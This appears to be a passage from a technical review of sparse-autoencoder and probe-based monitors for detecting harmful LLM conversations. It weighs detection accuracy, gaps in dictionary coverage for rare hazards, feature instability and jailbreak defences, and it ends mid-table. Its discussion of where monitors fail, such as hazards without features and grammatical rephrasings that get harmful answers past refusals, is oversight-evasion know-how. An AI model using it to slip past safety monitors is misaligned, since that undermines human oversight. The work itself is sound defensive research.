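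The choice of classifier is another possible reason. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on each input. A random forest combines many decision trees trained on different samples of the data, and XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The company used a random forest for features and XGBoost for raw activations because each performed best on its input, but it does not say which data it compared them on. A tree tests one coordinate at a time, which suits features better than raw activations. If Goodfire compared the classifiers on synthetic messages, a simple linear probe might have transferred to real messages better than XGBoost did.

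Goodfire also randomly changed the labels of some training tokens from one class of personal data to another. Features generally held up better at every error rate from 1% to 50%, including on English data. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage on average across their tasks. Since one study used random forests and the other logistic regression, it is unclear whether the task or the classifier explains the different results.

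### Detector size

A smaller detector can also be worth building if it is equally accurate. Mallagundla and Patel report this advantage for TopicScope, which labels every token of a conversation with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and small transformers on synthetic conversations. Each detector received either 150 features from each of the language model's last ten layers or the full activations of those layers.

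In Gemma 3 4B, the recurrent detector had a macro-F1 of 96.4% on features chosen with the help of labels and 96.3% on raw activations. The transformer scored 95.0% and 94.9%. The convolutional detector did better on raw activations, with 97.5% against 95.5%. On text the model generated, the detectors worked at least as well with raw activations as with the features. The paper concludes that accuracy does not require the SAE.

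The detectors on features were much smaller because their input had 1,500 numbers per token instead of 25,600. But computing those 1,500 numbers requires the parts of the SAE encoders for the chosen features, which add 3.84 million parameters. The third column of this table includes these parameters.

| Detector for Gemma 3 4B | On features | On features, with encoder parts | On raw activations |
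|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 2.1 million | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional network | 3.6 million | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 1.4 million | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

Counted this way, the raw-activation detectors are 1.3 to 3.5 times as large, rather than 2.7 to 10 times. The saving may not require a dictionary. One could learn to compress each layer's 2,560 numbers directly to 150, which would also take 3.84 million parameters for ten layers. The study does not include that baseline, so the SAE may be only one of several ways to narrow the input. One advantage of the SAE is that a person can inspect what each number it produces responds to.

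The recurrent detector did much worse when Mallagundla and Patel picked the features with the highest total strength, without using topic labels. Its macro-F1 fell from 96.4% to 87.4%. On text generated by Gemma 3 4B, the share of tokens the detector assigned to a topic the user had asked about fell from 95% to 69%. Developers who use a dictionary to reduce labelling may therefore still need labels to choose features.

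### Where the studies differ

| Study | Task | Baseline on raw activations | Main score | Better input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | harmful intent, with unfamiliar jailbreaks | linear probe | AUC | raw activations |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | best of five classifiers | AUC | raw activations, on average |
| Rahman | jailbreaks, in four models | linear probe | AUC | raw activations |
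| Gallifant and colleagues | toxicity and harmful prompts | linear probe on the last token | macro-F1 | features |
| Goodfire | personal data in real messages | XGBoost, random forest, attention probes | recall | features |
| Mallagundla and Patel | topic of each token | the same detectors on full activations | macro-F1 | about equal, or raw activations |

The scores are not comparable between rows. F1 and recall depend on the alarm threshold, and F1 also depends on how common positive cases are, while AUC depends on neither. One detector could rank cases better than another and still have a lower F1 because its threshold was badly chosen for the new data.

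The baselines matter more, and Gallifant and colleagues had the weakest one, so their result gives someone building a monitor little reason to use a feature dictionary. Goodfire's result is harder to dismiss, but detecting names and addresses may suit features better than detecting harmful intent does. Whether a token belongs to a phone number is a fairly concrete question that depends mostly on nearby text, while harmful intent depends on the whole request and on what one counts as harmful. None of these studies has shown features beating an attention probe at detecting dangerous requests.

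### Whether features can add anything

There is also a theoretical argument against features. The SAE computes them from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. In terms of mutual information, for any label y,

MI(f(x), y) ≤ MI(x, y)

This is true of every function f. A commenter on the DeepMind post went further and argued that a classifier on features can represent only a subset of what a linear probe can, because an SAE encoder is basically linear.

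That second step is wrong, because the ReLU is not linear. Suppose a model stores weapons and fraud in opposite directions along one axis, so that the activation x is 2 for a token about weapons, −2 for one about fraud and 0 for a harmless one. An SAE might have one feature with strength ReLU(x) and another with strength ReLU(−x). Their sum is 2 for weapons, 2 for fraud and 0 for the harmless token, so an alarm that goes off when the sum exceeds 1 catches both dangerous tokens and ignores the harmless one.

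A linear probe wx + c cannot flag both subjects without also flagging the harmless token. Flagging both requires 2w + c > 0 and −2w + c > 0. Together these imply c > 0, and c is the harmless token's score. A linear rule on features can therefore be a non-linear rule on activations.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and directions for different subjects are mostly close to perpendicular. If weapons had the direction (1, 0) and fraud (0, 1), a probe with w = (1, 1) would detect both. This may be why linear probes do so well in practice. Where linear probes fail, a small neural network trained on raw activations can also learn a non-linear rule, and Kantamneni and colleagues included such networks among their baselines.

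A classifier on features may still generalise differently, because the information in an input doesn't determine which rule a classifier learns from limited data. Suppose that every harmful training prompt carries a signal of harmful intent with strength 2 and an accidental formatting pattern with strength 1. Harmless prompts have neither, and a classifier has to give the harmful ones a score of 10. Among the weights that produce this score, an L2 penalty is smallest with 4 on intent and 2 on formatting (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10), while an L1 penalty is smallest with 5 on intent and none on formatting.

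On new prompts without the formatting pattern, the L2 classifier's score drops to 8, while the L1 classifier's stays at 10. But if the accidental pattern is the stronger signal in the training data, the L1 classifier puts all its weight on that pattern and its score drops to 0, while the L2 classifier still scores 2. A sparse classifier concentrates its weight on the strongest signals, so it does better than the L2 classifier when those are the right signals and worse when they are accidental.

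Smith and colleagues came to a similar view after seeing their results. A dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case there is no reason to expect a sparse classifier to use the meaningful ones. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may have learned those concepts badly, or that the dictionary may lack some of them. They suspect a mixture of these causes.

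### What a failed sparse classifier shows

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating the DeepMind result as a test of dictionaries. He argued that even if an SAE split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, a classifier on a few of those features might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they do not, the result reflects a limitation of interpretability more generally, and improving the dictionary would not help.

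Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that the team had based its decision on several failures, including missing features and low sensitivity. He also thought the size of the gap mattered, and would have been satisfied if features had performed almost as well as the probe. A clear gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not one of the concepts the model uses. Either way, a tool that performs poorly on such an important task is harder to justify on practical grounds.

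Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse classifiers, and the example with the two penalties shows how even a perfect dictionary could produce a poor classifier. The objection doesn't apply to the probe on reconstructions, which was not restricted to a few features. That probe's loss of 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts is direct evidence that the SAE had dropped or distorted something relevant.

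In the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their study, a reader also doubted that an ideal SAE would pass the test. The reader thought using the same layer for all 113 tasks was unfair to SAEs, because if a layer represents a concept only indirectly, an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues, while a classifier on 16 features cannot. One person replied that this does favour probes somewhat, but predicted that trying more layers would make little difference.

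Alternatively, a feature may track the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. The feature would then score worse on the benchmark but might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter who raised this possibility suggested trying to predict whether a model will refuse. In a related test, Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether Gemma 2 9B would answer factual questions correctly. Features generally did better than raw activations, though the baseline again used only the last token.

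Marks proposed a test in which people use their understanding of features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had removed the influence of gender from an occupation classifier by deleting gender-related features, without any examples labelled by gender. He later noted that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The approach might still help with a shortcut that no list of words captures. For example, a scam monitor might have learned to treat poor English as evidence of fraud. An engineer could remove the features for grammatical errors even without a collection of honest but badly written emails.

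### Choosing a detector

For a known category with labelled examples, the evidence favours a linear or attention probe on raw activations. According to Mallagundla and Patel, Goodfire also recommended against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance, in practical guidance published in September 2026. This recommendation is notable because Goodfire built the detector that provides the strongest evidence for using features.

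Training a probe requires labelled examples, so without them a watch list may be the only way to begin. People can then label the examples it flags, and the engineer can use those labels to train a probe. The probe will miss what the watch list misses unless the engineer also collects examples from other sources.

Published results conflict on whether features or raw activations work better when the monitor faces data unlike its training data. Raw activations did better in the DeepMind study, and features did better in the Rakuten study. A few hundred labelled messages from the real setting would be more informative than either study, even if the engineer can use them only to compare detectors and not to train them. The comparison should include an attention probe and, if the budget allows, a small fine-tuned text classifier.

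The best reason to use an SAE is a need for explanation, and a different method can do the detecting. Rahman proposes a two-stage design called InterpGuard. A linear probe on raw activations checks every prompt, and it had an AUC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets it was not trained on. The system runs the SAE only on flagged prompts and shows a reviewer the labels of the strongest features. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features had a safety-related label.

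That percentage would be more informative alongside the same figure for harmless prompts. If news articles about crime also activate such features, the features' labels will make false alarms look justified. The probe may also have raised the alarm in response to something in the prompt that the strongest features don't represent.

The earlier formula explains a probe's score more faithfully by splitting it into contributions from the features, the SAE residual and a constant. Suppose the constant is zero and a score of 3.0 consists of 1.2 from a feature for fraud, 0.5 from one for urgent requests and 1.3 from the residual. The reviewer can see that the fraud feature contributed to the alarm and that the features leave 43% of the score unexplained.

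Engineers can also use features to check training data for shortcuts without having a dictionary for the monitored model. Smith and colleagues point out that the flaws are in the data, so an engineer can run the examples through a smaller model with a public dictionary, such as Gemma 2. Someone building a probe for a large proprietary model could find and correct a difference in formatting this way, without paying to train an SAE on that model.

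## Estimating which dangerous concepts the dictionary lacks

When a watch list raises no alarm, the conversation is usually harmless, but the feature for its subject may have failed to fire, or the dictionary may have no such feature. Sensitivity tests measure how often an existing feature fails to fire, so they cannot find concepts the dictionary lacks.

Suppose that 1% of conversations are harmful, and that a watch list flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A conversation that raises no alarm then has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the dictionary covers the subjects of only 60% of the harmful conversations, and the watch list catches 90% of those, the chance rises to about 0.5%, which is about half the original 1%. When a subject has no feature, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that a conversation about it is harmless, because harmful conversations on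 that subject pass as often as harmless ones.

### How complete the Claude dictionaries are

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had a feature for every concept in certain families. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, for example "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described each feature, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" was barely enough.

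Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet a search found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the 34M dictionary. A model can therefore answer questions about a dangerous subject even when the dictionary has no feature for it that a watch list could include.

The 60% is a rough figure. The test would miss a borough's feature if it ranked sixth on the last token or had a misleading description. The test may also have counted features that don't fire on most texts about the borough, because the raters accepted features based on their descriptions.

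The team then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing names with few other meanings. They estimated how common each concept was by counting its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAE's training data. This overcounts words with other meanings, such as "lead". Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while elements with few or no mentions did not.

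The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a feature was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

| Dictionary | Alive features | One divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4M | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

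When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive features in the dictionary, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Each curve rises gradually, so some concepts below the threshold have features and some above it don't.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is often about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary with N alive features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some independent support from a vision model, reporting that SAE features matched the common body parts of fish in photographs well, but rare ones much less well.

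The team had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but readers of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guessed the number of features in a model of about 70 billion parameters. One estimate squares the width of the residual stream, about 8,200, and gets 67 million. Another assumes that the model has memorised 6 billion bits and that each feature stands for 12 of them, which gives 500 million. These estimates are about 6 and 42 times the number of alive features in the 34M dictionary.

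### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

If a hazardous concept appears once in a billion tokens of the SAE's training text, the frequency rule implies that a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have an even chance of including it. That is 83 times as many alive features as the 34M dictionary has. If the same share of features died in training, the larger dictionary would need nearly 3 billion features in total.

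Training compute would grow faster than the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a dictionary about 83 times larger would need about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, times as much compute.

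Changing the training text seems to take much less compute. Suppose the concept appears only in biology texts, which make up 1% of the SAE's training data. If an engineer raises their share to 90%, the concept becomes 90 times as frequent and appears about once in 11 million tokens. This is close to the threshold for the 34M dictionary, so an SAE of that size would have roughly an even chance of learning a feature for it.

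This calculation is an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues measured the rule on names of everyday things, each a single word, while a hazardous concept may be a procedure that different writers describe in different words. Their SAE data also resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained the model, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's training data matters. If the latter matters, changing the SAE's data would help less. Oversampling did give the bioweapons researchers a feature for modifying pathogens, which suggests that the SAE's data matter at least to some extent.

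Raising biology's share of the data from 1% to 90% also cuts everything else from 99% to 10%, so a concept that appears only in other texts becomes about ten times rarer. A fraud concept that previously had an even chance of getting a feature would now probably have none. An engineer who wants to monitor both subjects would need a larger dictionary or a separate one for each.

### An upper limit for a watch list

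A simple bound shows how gaps in the dictionary limit a watch list. Let q_k be the share of harmful traffic that concerns concept k. Let c_k be 1 if the dictionary has a feature for the concept and 0 if it does not, and let s_k be that feature's sensitivity. Then

detection rate ≤ Σ q_k c_k s_k

The true rate can be lower than the bound, because the engineer may not have found every useful feature and because a higher alarm threshold reduces sensitivity. The bound does not count accidental alarms, in which a feature for one subject fires on a conversation about another.

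If the dictionary covers 60% of harmful traffic, the same share as for the boroughs, and every feature has a sensitivity of 0.9, the watch list can catch at most 54% of harmful traffic. Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 60%.

Coverage in this formula means the share of traffic, which can differ greatly from the share of concepts. In the following invented example, the dictionary covers three of four concepts but 95% of the harmful traffic.

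| Concept | Share of harmful traffic | Feature in dictionary | Sensitivity | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 50% | yes | 0.9 | 45% |
| Illegal drugs | 30% | yes | 0.8 | 24% |
| Stolen bank cards | 15% | yes | 0.6 | 9% |
| A rare biological hazard | 5% | no | none | 0% |

The bound is 78% overall, but the watch list catches none of the conversations about the biological hazard. The frequency rule makes this pattern likely, because the concepts an SAE misses are mostly rare. If some of those rare concepts are also the most harmful, an operator needs to know the detection rate for each concept as well as the total.

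The bound applies to alarms based on a concept's own feature. A classifier on all the features can do better because a combination of features can identify a concept that lacks its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still identify it through one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. A hazardous technique without its own feature might likewise activate a pathogen feature and a laboratory methods feature, each at strength 2. Homework might activate only the first and a lab manual only the second, also at strength 2. A classifier that adds the two strengths and raises an alarm above 3 would flag only the hazardous technique. A watch list that checks each feature separately could catch it only by also flagging the homework or the manual.

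The classifier can learn such a rule only from labelled examples of the hazard or of something very similar. Combining features also fails when a harmless text activates the same ones, as a paper on vaccine production might. And it can't recover information that the dictionary failed to capture. In the DeepMind experiment on harmful intent, even a probe that could use every feature did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on raw activations.

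### Splitting and absorption

Some of the additional features in a larger dictionary represent new concepts, while others divide a concept that a smaller dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. The eleven San Francisco features in the 34M dictionary are an example of splitting. Near them, Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the 1M dictionary.

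Splitting can remove the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If a fraud feature similarly split into features for lottery scams, fake invoices and romance scams, a watch list with all three could still miss a new kind of fraud.

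In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing wherever a more specific one can take its place, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents pathogens in general by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the pathogen is smallpox, so a text about smallpox has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this exactly with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE whose smallpox feature has the combined direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only that feature, at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A penalty that counts active features is also lower for the second SAE, which uses one feature instead of two.

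The encoder must then keep the pathogen feature off for smallpox. It can do so with the vector (1, −1), which gives a strength of 1 for other pathogens and 0 for smallpox. An engineer who tested this feature on texts about a dozen other diseases would find nothing wrong with it. Adding the smallpox feature to the watch list would cover the missed texts, but the engineer has to know to look for that feature.

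Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because the correct answer is known for every word. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words beginning with S and misses the rest for no apparent reason. The absorption score is the share of words that the main feature misses but other features cover. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature misses three words out of ten and other features cover all three, so the score is 30%.

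*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a similar test for splitting, in which a letter's feature counts as split if using an additional feature to detect the letter raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Neither test measures how often features for weapons or fraud have such gaps. But an engineer can apply the method to a danger by collecting texts about many specific cases of it and checking which other features fire where the general one doesn't.

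Dictionary size probably affects both problems, but the evidence is partly indirect. He and colleagues found that, on attention-layer outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with about 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 when both had the same number of active features. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible explanations but did not measure either.

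A dictionary can also be so small that it blends related concepts. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates this on artificial data in which a rare concept appears only with a broader one, in a fifth of the broader one's cases. An SAE with a single feature learned a mixture of the two. The feature was about a quarter as similar to the rare concept as to the broad one, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not solve the problem. A hazardous technique too rare for its own feature might likewise slightly increase the activation of a general biology feature. But ordinary biology can also activate that feature strongly, so no threshold would isolate the technique.

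### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

Whether a dictionary has a particular feature also depends on chance, because an SAE starts training from random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in those starting weights. The paper pairs each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other and counts the feature as shared if the two encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors do too.

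For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, 42% were shared. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of an average dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The unmatched features were generally those that fired least often, although some fired frequently. One dictionary may therefore have a feature for a rare danger that another dictionary trained on the same text lacks.

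*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or, less often, in almost none. The figure may be higher because the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, or the test was looser, since it compared only decoder vectors.

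The features that almost never recurred were rarer and less important to the model. Removing four times as many of them as stable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction. Many of them responded to fragments of words, so their descriptions used the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. A second run may therefore represent the same information with a different combination of features, which makes an unmatched feature weaker evidence of a missing concept than the sharing rates suggest. A classifier on all the features could learn that combination from labelled examples, but a watch list needs a single feature that responds to the concept.

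One remedy is to search several dictionaries. If a concept has a 50% chance of getting a feature in each run, and the runs are independent, it has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of three dictionaries. The real gain would probably be smaller because all the runs use the same training text. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs to build a new SAE, but they kept those that recurred most often. For a monitor, this selection could discard the rare features that made pooling worthwhile.

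Two runs also allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous concepts both dictionaries lack, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search finds features for 40 dangerous concepts in one dictionary and 30 in another, with 24 in both. The second dictionary has 60% of the concepts found in the first. If it also has 60% of all dangerous concepts, there are 50 in total. The two dictionaries together have 46 of these, so 4 are missing from both. This estimate is likely to be too low, because common concepts tend to get features in both dictionaries.

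Engineers should be careful about choosing features by their importance to the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked GPT-2 features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

Delisle and Tan traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. In the middle layers they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different sets of features, and each run produces a different set. Ablating one feature from the set upsets the balance among the others, so the ablated feature looks important. When they removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5%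 of the top 50 features recurred in the models they had found to be affected.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* includes an earlier and much rougher check on dangerous content specifically. The essay compares the 22 features on the published list of additional safety-relevant features from the 1M dictionary with the list from the 34M dictionary. Seven had a related feature on the second list in some form. The other 15 did not, including features for phishing, for steps in building a nuclear weapon, and for harm and abuse. The essay concludes that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features.

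A commenter replied that the published lists were not exhaustive, and gave 80% odds that someone with access to the full dictionary could find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The author agreed that this was plausible but wondered how Anthropic had found the features, since some pairs across the two lists matched too neatly to have been found by random checking.

The commenter's objection is strong because the tally compares two lists rather than the dictionaries themselves. The tally also depends on how loosely the author matches entries. The author matched "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a feature for deceiving people but found no match for phishing, although the larger dictionary has a feature for scam emails. A better test would run the same prompts about each danger through both dictionaries and see which features activate.

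### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

The share of variance that an SAE explains may look like a measure of completeness, but it can be very misleading. If a share w of the variance lies along the single dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for about 97% of the variance (w ≈ 0.97). Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, which is about 13% of the variance outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs left 0.04% of the total unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The effect is smaller in some public dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where leaving out the dominant direction makes the unexplained share about 2.1 times as large.

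Even the corrected figure cannot show that rare concepts have features, because it is an average over all tokens, which rare concepts barely affect. The figure could rise from 99% to 99.9% without the SAE learning any concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues note that the term is used for several different quantities. Some of it may be structure that does not suit a sparse dictionary, such as information present on nearly every token. Some may come from errors in fitting the dictionary. They also discuss a study by Engels and colleagues, who found that the error falls towards a constant, following a power law, as the dictionary grows. The source of this constant is unresolved, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a larger dictionary could remove.

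If a linear function can predict part of the SAE residual, the dictionary may have missed some concepts, but shrinkage can also make the residual predictable, and the prediction doesn't show which concepts are missing. A detector can still use the residual when its contents haven't been identified, as in the bioweapons experiment. Because the detector learns from labelled prompts, this helps with a known danger that has no feature, but not with one that nobody has thought to label.

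### Dictionaries for a single subject

*Resurrecting the Salmon* takes oversampling further by training SAEs only on text from one field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, to train SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. At the same number of active features, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. They had features for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis and sensations of taste.

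The paper concludes that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features it needs for such a field, but its evidence doesn't establish this. Explained variance is a poor measure of how well an SAE captures rare concepts, and a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens would appear only once in the training set. About 183,000 of the examples also come from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions. A dictionary trained on them may have good features for exam questions about a disease but poor ones for a user's request about it.

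The approach makes most sense for monitoring when an engineer already knows which field to worry about and can collect varied text from it. The engineer can then repeat the borough test with a list of concepts from that field, first checking that the model has learned each concept and then looking for a feature for it. If the model has learned a concept but the dictionary lacks it, the engineer has reason to use a probe for that concept instead. A dictionary for biology still doesn't help detect dangers in chemistry or finance.

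### Detection without a list of known harms

Another approach is to describe what harmless conversations look like and flag whatever does not fit. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained such detectors on safe examples only, about 206,000 per model. They recorded the activation at the last token of the model's answer and converted it into SAE features.

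The method relies on "local sparsity", meaning that similar safe inputs tend to activate the same few features. The dictionary for Llama 3 8B had 16,384 features, but a typical group of similar inputs varied mainly along about 22 directions. This makes it practical to learn what is normal for each group from a limited number of examples.

The simpler of their two detectors sorts the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that fire most often on safe data. It assigns a new answer to the nearest cluster and computes

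score = Σ |f_j(x) − μ_j|

where the sum runs over the kept features and μ_j is the average strength of feature j in the cluster. Suppose a cluster of cookery answers has average strengths of 2, 1 and 0 on three features. An answer with strengths 2, 1.5 and 0 scores 0.5, while one with 0, 1 and 3 scores 5 and looks suspicious.

The other detector learns a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster and uses the length of the residual as its score. It has an advantage when the dictionary is incomplete, because a concept without a feature can still affect the score by being hard to reconstruct. Such a concept can affect the first detector only by changing the strengths of other features.

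The table compares the residual-based detector with a linear probe trained on labelled examples of harm. The researchers tested both on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreak attacks.

| Model | AUC, safe data only | AUC, linear probe | Detection rate at 5% false positives, safe data only | The same, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896 | 0.993 | 68.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912 | 0.972 | 45.0% | 90.5% |
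| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.993 | 58.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.990 | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 35.9% | 87.6% |

An AUC above 0.9 without any examples of harm is a good result, but the labels are of limited use for detection. On Llama 3 8B, the detector missed more than half of the harmful cases while flagging one in twenty harmless answers.

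The dictionary's contribution is also unclear. A standard Gaussian mixture model of the raw activations had an average AUC of 0.903 on the five larger models, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two feature-based detectors. Some of the harmful test prompts may also have led to refusals. The detectors read the end of the model's answer, so they may partly have detected unusual answers such as these instead of harmful subjects.

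A more serious problem is that unfamiliar text is often harmless. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless data that were absent from training, one of them a set of ordinary requests for help. The simpler detector's AUC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means the detector tended to score harmless cases as more suspicious than harmful ones.

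The researchers corrected this by adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. Harmful and unfamiliar harmless examples tended to fall into different clusters, so the correction needed few labels. The AUC of the simpler detector rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, about as high as the linear probe's on the same test. However, the detector now needs examples of harm. Those examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, so these scores don't measure whether it would catch a kind of harm that nobody had labelled.

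## Testing the monitor on unfamiliar wording, languages and models

A monitor can miss harmful content even when the dictionary has the right feature and the engineer has put it on the watch list. The feature may not activate if a user phrases the request differently, writes in another language or spreads the request over several messages. It may also stop working when the developer updates the model. A test can reveal each of these failures if it includes the right comparison.

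### Grammatical form

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the grammatical form of a request affects whether models refuse it. They started with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, all phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each request in seven other grammatical forms that kept its meaning. They then gave the harmful versions to 16 models, ten times each, and measured the share that got a harmful answer at least once. Depending on the model, the grammatical form with the highest share exceeded commands by 15 to 71 percentage points.

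The models' internal activity was more stable. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful commands and for harmless ones, then classified each new prompt by which average its activations were closer to. This classifier was right about 70% of the time, both on commands and on the other forms. That is a weak result, since guessing would be right half the time, but it suggests that the models still represented the harm in requests they failed to refuse.

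Refusal depended partly on grammar. In Gemma-2 2B, the researchers found a feature whose label describes imperative verbs. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 of the harmful non-command prompts it had previously answered. Three random features had the same effect on only 18% of prompts on average. Strengthening the imperative feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless prompts it had answered. A monitor built from features that predict refusal could therefore partly detect commands, and would raise fewer alarms on the grammatical forms the model is more likely to answer.

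A classifier can also learn from its training data to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their grammar. The DeepMind team had to clean its data because only the harmless prompts contained questions. To test for this problem, an engineer can write each harmful and harmless request in several forms and compare the detection and false-positive rates for each form. The worst result will look bad partly by chance. For example, if there are seven forms, each with a true detection rate of 80% and 100 independent test prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 75% on average. To avoid this bias, the engineer can use half of the requests to find the worst form and the other half to measure its detection rate.

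More varied training data can help. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model twice, first with safety examples that were all commands and then with examples in many grammatical forms. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 85% to 8% in the worst form, but it rose from 0% to 23% for commands, perhaps because the second training set had fewer harmful commands. An engineer who adds new forms to a monitor's training data should therefore also repeat the old tests. The study used only English prompts, so it doesn't show whether grammar matters as much in other languages.

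### Features that fall silent in a jailbreak

Assogba and colleagues used the features they found to change in a jailbreak to build a defence called CC-Delta. While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts those features back towards their strengths on the plain request, which makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks without retraining it.

The team tested four models on twelve fixed jailbreaks. Two automatic judges rated how harmful the answers were, and the safety score is 100 minus their average rating. In the table, no defence was allowed to lower any of three measures of general performance by more than 10 points.

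| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Similar shift on raw activations | Safety reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
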